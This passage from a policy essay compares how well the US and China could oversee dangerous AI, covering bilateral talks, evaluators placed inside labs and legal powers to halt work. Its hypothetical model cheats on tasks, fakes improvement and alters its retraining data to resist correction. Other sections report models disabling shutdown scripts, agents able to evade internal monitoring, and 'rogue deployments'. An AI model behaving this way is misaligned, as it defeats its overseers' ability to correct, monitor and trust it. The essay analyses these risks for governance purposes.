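Some evidence suggests that China's leaders are genuinely worried. They need the talks for appearances less than they did in 2024, since China already has its own international forums for AI, and its foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Xi told a domestic and foreign audience in July that AI must not escape human control. Chinese experts also name the same dangers as their Western colleagues, and some called for renewed talks months before Trump's visit.

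Sceptics think Beijing has other motives for the talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects that it won't negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks and "maximum pressure" through export controls. Kimmel says American hawks have a related worry that China gains from long negotiations because they delay measures it dislikes. Talks also make Beijing look like a responsible power, and American officials might reward it with better access to chips or models.

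Some evidence supports this suspicion. China complained about technology restrictions in Geneva, and in June 2026 the party's newspaper, People's Daily, welcomed the new dialogue but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Chips also came up in May. A Fudan University commentary reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged after the summit that Trump had announced that China could buy certain chips.

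The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. This is only modest evidence that China would hold AI talks without concessions on chips, because it had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, including about $60 billion in tariff reductions.

The Chinese government probably both fears engineered pandemics and wants better chips, and its officials see American restrictions as unfair whatever they think about AI safety. The talks depend on which of these motives China would put first if it had to give something up.

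### What does Washington want?

On the American side, the talks look in many ways like a by-product of Bessent's trade negotiations. The White House left AI out of its written account in May, and its three sentences on AI in September appeared in the same document as a Chinese plan to import coal. Kimmel notes that governments sometimes want a dialogue mainly to have one more result to announce at a summit.

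According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators instead say that Trump's team asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This explanation is hard to reconcile with American models' lead of several months, but it shows that each side suspects the other of using safety to gain an advantage.

The better argument that the US is sincere is that Bessent raised a real danger when he didn't have to. The spread of powerful models to terrorists is a catastrophic risk, and the US can't deal with it alone while Chinese companies publish the weights of some of the best models. But Bessent's aim also suits American companies, whose main open-weight competitors are Chinese. The administration has said little in the talks about dangers that would require restraint from American developers, and Trump said in September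 that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

The concern seems real but narrow. Bessent and the security officials behind the June executive order worry about misuse by outsiders. Trump, who would have to approve any limit on American companies, has treated AI as a race to win.

### A test that would cost something

A joint working group on biological weapons would be a better test of each government's motives than another summit statement or an incident report that both sides kept secret, either of which would reveal little. Each government would name the agency responsible and send people who test models. They could begin by comparing how they measure whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, without exchanging model weights or dangerous instructions.

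Kimmel's small survey suggests that such a group is worth trying but might struggle. He asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial safety dialogues to rate twelve topics for their value and their chances of progress. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse ranked near the top on the combined ratings. But the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. A survey of thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts can't settle the question, though the officials' pessimism comes from experience.

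China would pass its part of the test if it sent its testers without asking for chips or access to American models in return. If it refused to start until Washington relaxed its export controls, the sceptics' reading would look much stronger. The United States would face its test when trade talks next broke down. If CAISI and the Energy Department kept meeting their Chinese counterparts after Bessent and He Lifeng stopped speaking, the dialogue would be hard to call a by-product of trade.

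## Which government could establish effective oversight: the arguments tested

To stop a dangerous AI project in time, a government has to find out about it, recognise the danger, have the power to halt the work and be willing to use that power. People who think China is better placed to do this usually point to its power over companies, while those who favour the United States point to its expertise and openness. Others think neither country can succeed alone.

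### The case for China

Victor Shih, a political scientist who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego, made much of the case for China in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. They spoke a few weeks after the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The Communist Party can make any company in China stop what it is doing.
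2. The party fears that a rival, whether abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to take its power.
3. An AI that nobody can control would threaten the party's power too.
4. The party would therefore stop a project that seemed likely to produce such an AI, even at great cost.

The cases of Ant, Didi and Manus support the first premise well. Shih goes further and is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can shut down its AI, but he infers this from the existence of teams with that power at every major Chinese internet company. When Patel asked what would prompt a shutdown, Shih's example was AI-generated content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than the censors could contain it. A team watching for that would check what a public product tells its users, and could easily miss a model in a closed laboratory that had learned to deceive its engineers.

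Shih argues mainly for the second premise. He says the party wants "a way of stopping everything if it comes to it", and he expects it to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, ready to shut the systems down.

The third premise is the weak one, because fear of rivals is mainly a reason to care about who controls AI. A party with that fear might welcome an extremely powerful AI that obeyed it, and even hurry to build one before a rival did. It has reason to fear the AI itself only if it believes the AI might not obey anyone. Some officials evidently think this is possible, since TC260 has described models disabling their own shutdown scripts. If the top leaders come to believe it too, their wish to stay in power would be a strong motive for safety, and perhaps a more dependable one than concern for the public.

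They would still need to hear about the dangerous project. Shih says that Xi has moved most decisions into small groups where nearly everyone ranks below him. Nobody in these groups would dare argue with him, and he purges officials who stall. A minister who has promised Xi that China will catch up with the United States has little reason to report that the country's best lab should stop work.

Shih also says that experts have many channels to the leadership, and that professors who lecture to the Politburo face unscripted questions. Xi could learn through those channels that AI might escape control, but they are less suited to reporting that a particular lab has just lost control of a model.

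The party's fear of losing power makes the problem worse. When Patel asked about China's zero-Covid policy, Shih said leaders will accept worse public health rather than give up some power by, for example, letting scientists become more independent. Independent scientists are the most likely to warn the party that a model is dangerous. So although fear of losing power would lead Beijing to stop an uncontrollable AI, it also makes Beijing less likely to hear about one.

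Chinese officials also have a mandate to promote growth. Shih believes that Xi personally wants to win the technological competition with the United States, and expects the government to help DeepSeek find chips. Shih sees no contradiction, because the party wants to be able to both speed up AI development and slow it down. But these goals could conflict when restraint matters most, since the model that most worries a lab may well be its best.

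China also appears to have fewer people studying whether models deceive or resist their developers. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found some concern in Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but far more discussion of these risks in American documents. Chinese researchers can learn from what American labs publish, but detecting deception in their own models is much harder than reading about how another lab did it.

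A hypothetical example can illustrate which of these objections matters most. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a warning reaches China's leaders in time, a 60 per cent chance that they then decide to stop the project, and a 95 per cent chance that the company obeys. The chance that the project is stopped is then about 17 per cent. Making companies perfectly obedient would raise it to only 18 per cent, while doubling the chance of a timely warning would raise it to 34 per cent. The speed with which Beijing stopped Ant's share sale is evidence about company obedience, which this example already assumes is very likely.

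### The case for the United States

The American argument is mostly about finding out:

1. The most capable labs are in the United States, along with much of the money and computing power behind them.
2. A dangerous model will therefore probably appear first where American law applies.
3. The country has government testers, outside assessors and academics who could recognise the danger.
4. If a company or an official tried to hide it, then employees, reporters or courts could expose it.
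5. The United States is therefore likely to learn of the danger in time to act.

The first two premises hold up fairly well. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites private AI investment of $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China in 2024. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out state funding, which matters more in China. American models also lead on most tests.

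The disputes over Anthropic are good evidence for the fourth premise. The press and the courts made public both the Commerce Department's letter and the Pentagon's case against the company, while the CAC could keep its national security findings against Didi secret. However, the American disclosures concerned government actions against a company that wanted to complain. A danger that the company itself wanted to hide would be harder to expose. The essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends much stronger whistleblower protections because the public can't otherwise be sure that a lab follows its own policies for models it never releases.

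Critics of the American case say that AI companies have too much influence. The companies spend heavily on elections, and President Trump postponed his June order on frontier models after industry leaders called him. The companies also decide how much outsiders see. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. But the government also forced Anthropic's two best models offline in June, so influence doesn't always protect a company in an emergency. Industry influence is probably a better explanation for why the country has so few permanent rules.

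Changes of administration, like the one that ended Biden's reporting requirement, are a more serious weakness. Elections can also remove bad rules, and California's law did not depend on who was president. But while a new president can restore a reporting requirement with a signature, replacing expert testers who have left for better-paid jobs takes longer.

The race with China could also make officials hesitate, because when a lab finds something alarming, nobody may know whether fixing it will take three weeks or a year.

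The argument's main gap is enforcement, because it only covers how the government would find out about a problem. Even if all the premises are true, no federal statute clearly lets anyone order a lab to stop developing a model.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Some of the best American oversight is voluntary. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explains the need for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often got only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for months, long enough for a misaligned model to set up unauthorised copies of itself or sabotage its successor's training. Testers who see only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere it runs.

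METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried a deeper assessment early in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

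On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

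A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward).

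OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

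Testers with this kind of access have already found problems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It has since started monitoring every such run of a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

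*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. This is a good reason to establish assessors' authority in law, but it doesn't make their present work useless, because a company that suddenly expelled METR would alarm its customers and the government.

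The redactions may be a bigger problem. In another review, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's help with research. A British parliamentary committee asked about the parts Anthropic had removed. In a letter of 4 December (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), the company declined to supply them because they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Elected representatives therefore know less about the pace of AI research at Anthropic than METR, a small non-profit, does. Anthropic accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

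This access has no known Chinese equivalent. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past assessments and labels those of American models "Partnership" and those of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". The nearest Chinese counterpart is probably Concordia AI's paid study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which relied on a customer's level of access. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its assessments. Chinese state testers may have private arrangements with labs, but the Asia Society analysts found no sign of them.

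### An unreleased model that resists correction

Suppose a lab has built its best model yet and uses it only for its own research. Engineers notice that it cheats on difficult tasks, so they retrain it to stop. It seems to improve, but a week later they discover that it has been faking the improvement and has altered the retraining data so that the correction won't last. The managers think they can fix this within a month or two and want to keep using the model in the meantime.

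| | A lab in Hangzhou | A lab in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who outside the lab would learn of it? | The provincial cyberspace office, if someone chose to tell it | Outside assessors, if the lab has them, and later the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Must the lab report it? | No binding AI rule clearly requires this | Probably, within 15 days, under SB 53 |
| Who could order a halt? | The CAC, the cabinet or the party leadership | Nobody clearly could, but the Commerce Department could bar foreign nationals from using the model |
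| Under what law? | Broad national security and cybersecurity rules, or a direct order from the party and cabinet | The Export Control Reform Act and related regulations |
| How fast, once officials decided? | Perhaps a day | Hours, but only for foreign nationals |

The Hangzhou lab needs no filing number for an internal model, and it largely controls its own ethics review. Even if the managers told the provincial office, the news would still have to go through the CAC to someone with the authority to shut down a leading lab. CAC officials know a great deal about banned content but probably much less about a model that tampers with its own training, so they would have to find outside experts and decide whether to believe them, which could take weeks.

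After that, stopping the lab would be easy. The CAC could open a security review, as it did with Didi, or the leadership could issue an order, as it did with private tutoring. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the cabinet suspend dangerous AI suggests that the existing law is unclear, but a Chinese lab would be unlikely to challenge the government in court.

In California, the lab's duty to report would depend on how the model behaved. If the model had openly refused to change and injured nobody, SB 53 probably wouldn't count that as a critical safety incident. The model in this example deceived its developer during ordinary work, so the lab would have to report it if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The lab would make that judgement first, and managers who wanted to keep using the model might decide that the risk hadn't risen enough to report. An employee who disagreed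 could report it to the state attorney general or federal authorities, with legal protection if managing such risks was part of the job.

The Office of Emergency Services couldn't order a halt after reading the report. It could alert federal officials, who could ask CAISI to examine the model if the lab agreed. The president could also use the Defense Production Act to demand information, as Biden did. But a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline would still let the lab's American employees use and train the model. Losing its foreign researchers' help might make the lab pause, or the lab might ask a judge to suspend the letter. The federal government would most likely pressure the lab informally, for example by having a cabinet secretary call and threaten its federal contracts. Depending on the company, that might work within an afternoon or not at all.

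In both countries, the result depends heavily on whether the managers are honest. If they report the problem promptly and plainly, China probably does better, because it has fewer obstacles to ordering a halt. If they hide it, the United States does better, because an outside assessor or an employee might reveal it. Managers who have just discovered a fault in their lab's most valuable product have strong reasons to play it down, so they seem more likely to hide it.

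### What the two countries have put in writing

This hypothetical relies on guesses about how officials and managers would behave. Researchers have also compared statements and writing about AI from each country, which are easier to check but are weaker evidence of what would happen in an emergency.

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials, leading academics and company experts. They found people in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control. But Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they call their method subjective, so we can't tell from the collection how common such worries were.

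Two of the statements also show that a quotation is weak evidence of what a government will do. In 2024, TC260 warned about models that deceive people or copy themselves, but the filing standard never included these risks. US congressman Don Beyer said the same year that he didn't think the country could ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. He is now a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft.

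Siddiqui and colleagues were more systematic. They gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including laws, standards and company reports. They sorted 430 quotations by risk or governance method, then graded how closely the two countries agreed.

| Agreement | On risks | On methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting a range of interested groups |
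| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, bias, weak cybersecurity | Model testing, outside audits, licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability, disclosure, controls on data and computing power |

Despite "moderate" agreement on dangerous capabilities, the Chinese and American approaches differ in an important way. One Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while Biden's order focused on how much AI would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already do with the internet. The benchmark's approach can miss a model that helps someone through each step without giving any single forbidden answer. The American documents mostly present independence as an advantage of outside audits, while the Chinese ones present third parties as an option for companies that lack the staff to test their own models.

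Much of the study's American evidence is out of date. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump has since revoked. The study also left out state laws and did not calculate how often its coders agreed. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that talks would not necessarily be most valuable on the topics where the two countries' documents agree.

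Prabhakar and colleagues provide a method for a newer comparison, which covers the policies of seven countries and the European Union as of 15 August 2026. Evaluators would score each from 1 to 5 on 25 criteria, such as whether a responsible person can pause a dangerous system, and cite the provision behind each score. They would score legal force separately from detail. For example, Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get a 2 for legal force, while South Korea's AI law would get a 5. Prabhakar and colleagues leave the full scoring of each country to future work, so they don't say whether China or the United States is ahead.

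Prabhakar and colleagues' method would probably underrate both governments. By default it excludes subnational law, so the American score would omit SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It also favours written duties, which they recognise can undervalue informal practices. An evaluator would have little to cite for a summons from the CAC, even though it may change a Chinese company's behaviour more than many statutes would.

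### The case that neither can do it alone

The argument for joint oversight starts from the fact that each government can stop only part of the world's AI development:

1. If one government halts a dangerous project, labs in the other country can carry on.
2. Those labs could build a similar model within months.
3. Each government knows this, so it will hesitate to halt its own labs.
4. An AI that escaped human control, or a pandemic that AI helped to start, would cross borders.
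5. Neither government can therefore protect even its own people by acting alone.

The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute, but the second affects the two countries differently. An American halt would delay the most capable models by about as long as the American lead, and perhaps longer, since Chinese labs reportedly rely on American chips. But even perfect control over Chinese companies wouldn't let Beijing stop the leading American labs, such as OpenAI, from building something dangerous. This limits the case for China more than doubts about Xi's motives do, at least while American labs remain ahead.

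The third premise depends on how long a halt lasts. American models kept their lead through the Fable 5 shutdown, but a government that expected a halt to last a year would have much more reason to wait for the other side to halt too.

American and Chinese officials can also use this argument as an excuse for doing nothing, by saying that rules are pointless until the other country agrees to them. But incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside assessors would be useful even if only one country had them.

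An agreement between the two governments would also need this domestic oversight. If either government promised the other that none of its labs was using a model that resisted correction, the promise would be worth little unless that government could verify it. Joint oversight is therefore a poor substitute for domestic oversight, although it could make long halts more acceptable.

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI, which mentions "unintended issues of control". Their cooperation has been less consistent since then. China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the United States declined to sign the declaration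 at the 2025 Paris summit.

In a 2023 statement quoted by Wasil and Durgin, scientists from both countries recommended red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, and also asked governments to preserve the ability to carry out such a shutdown. To do this for an unreleased model, the United States would first need a law that lets someone order the shutdown, and China would need a reliable way to learn that the model had crossed a red line.
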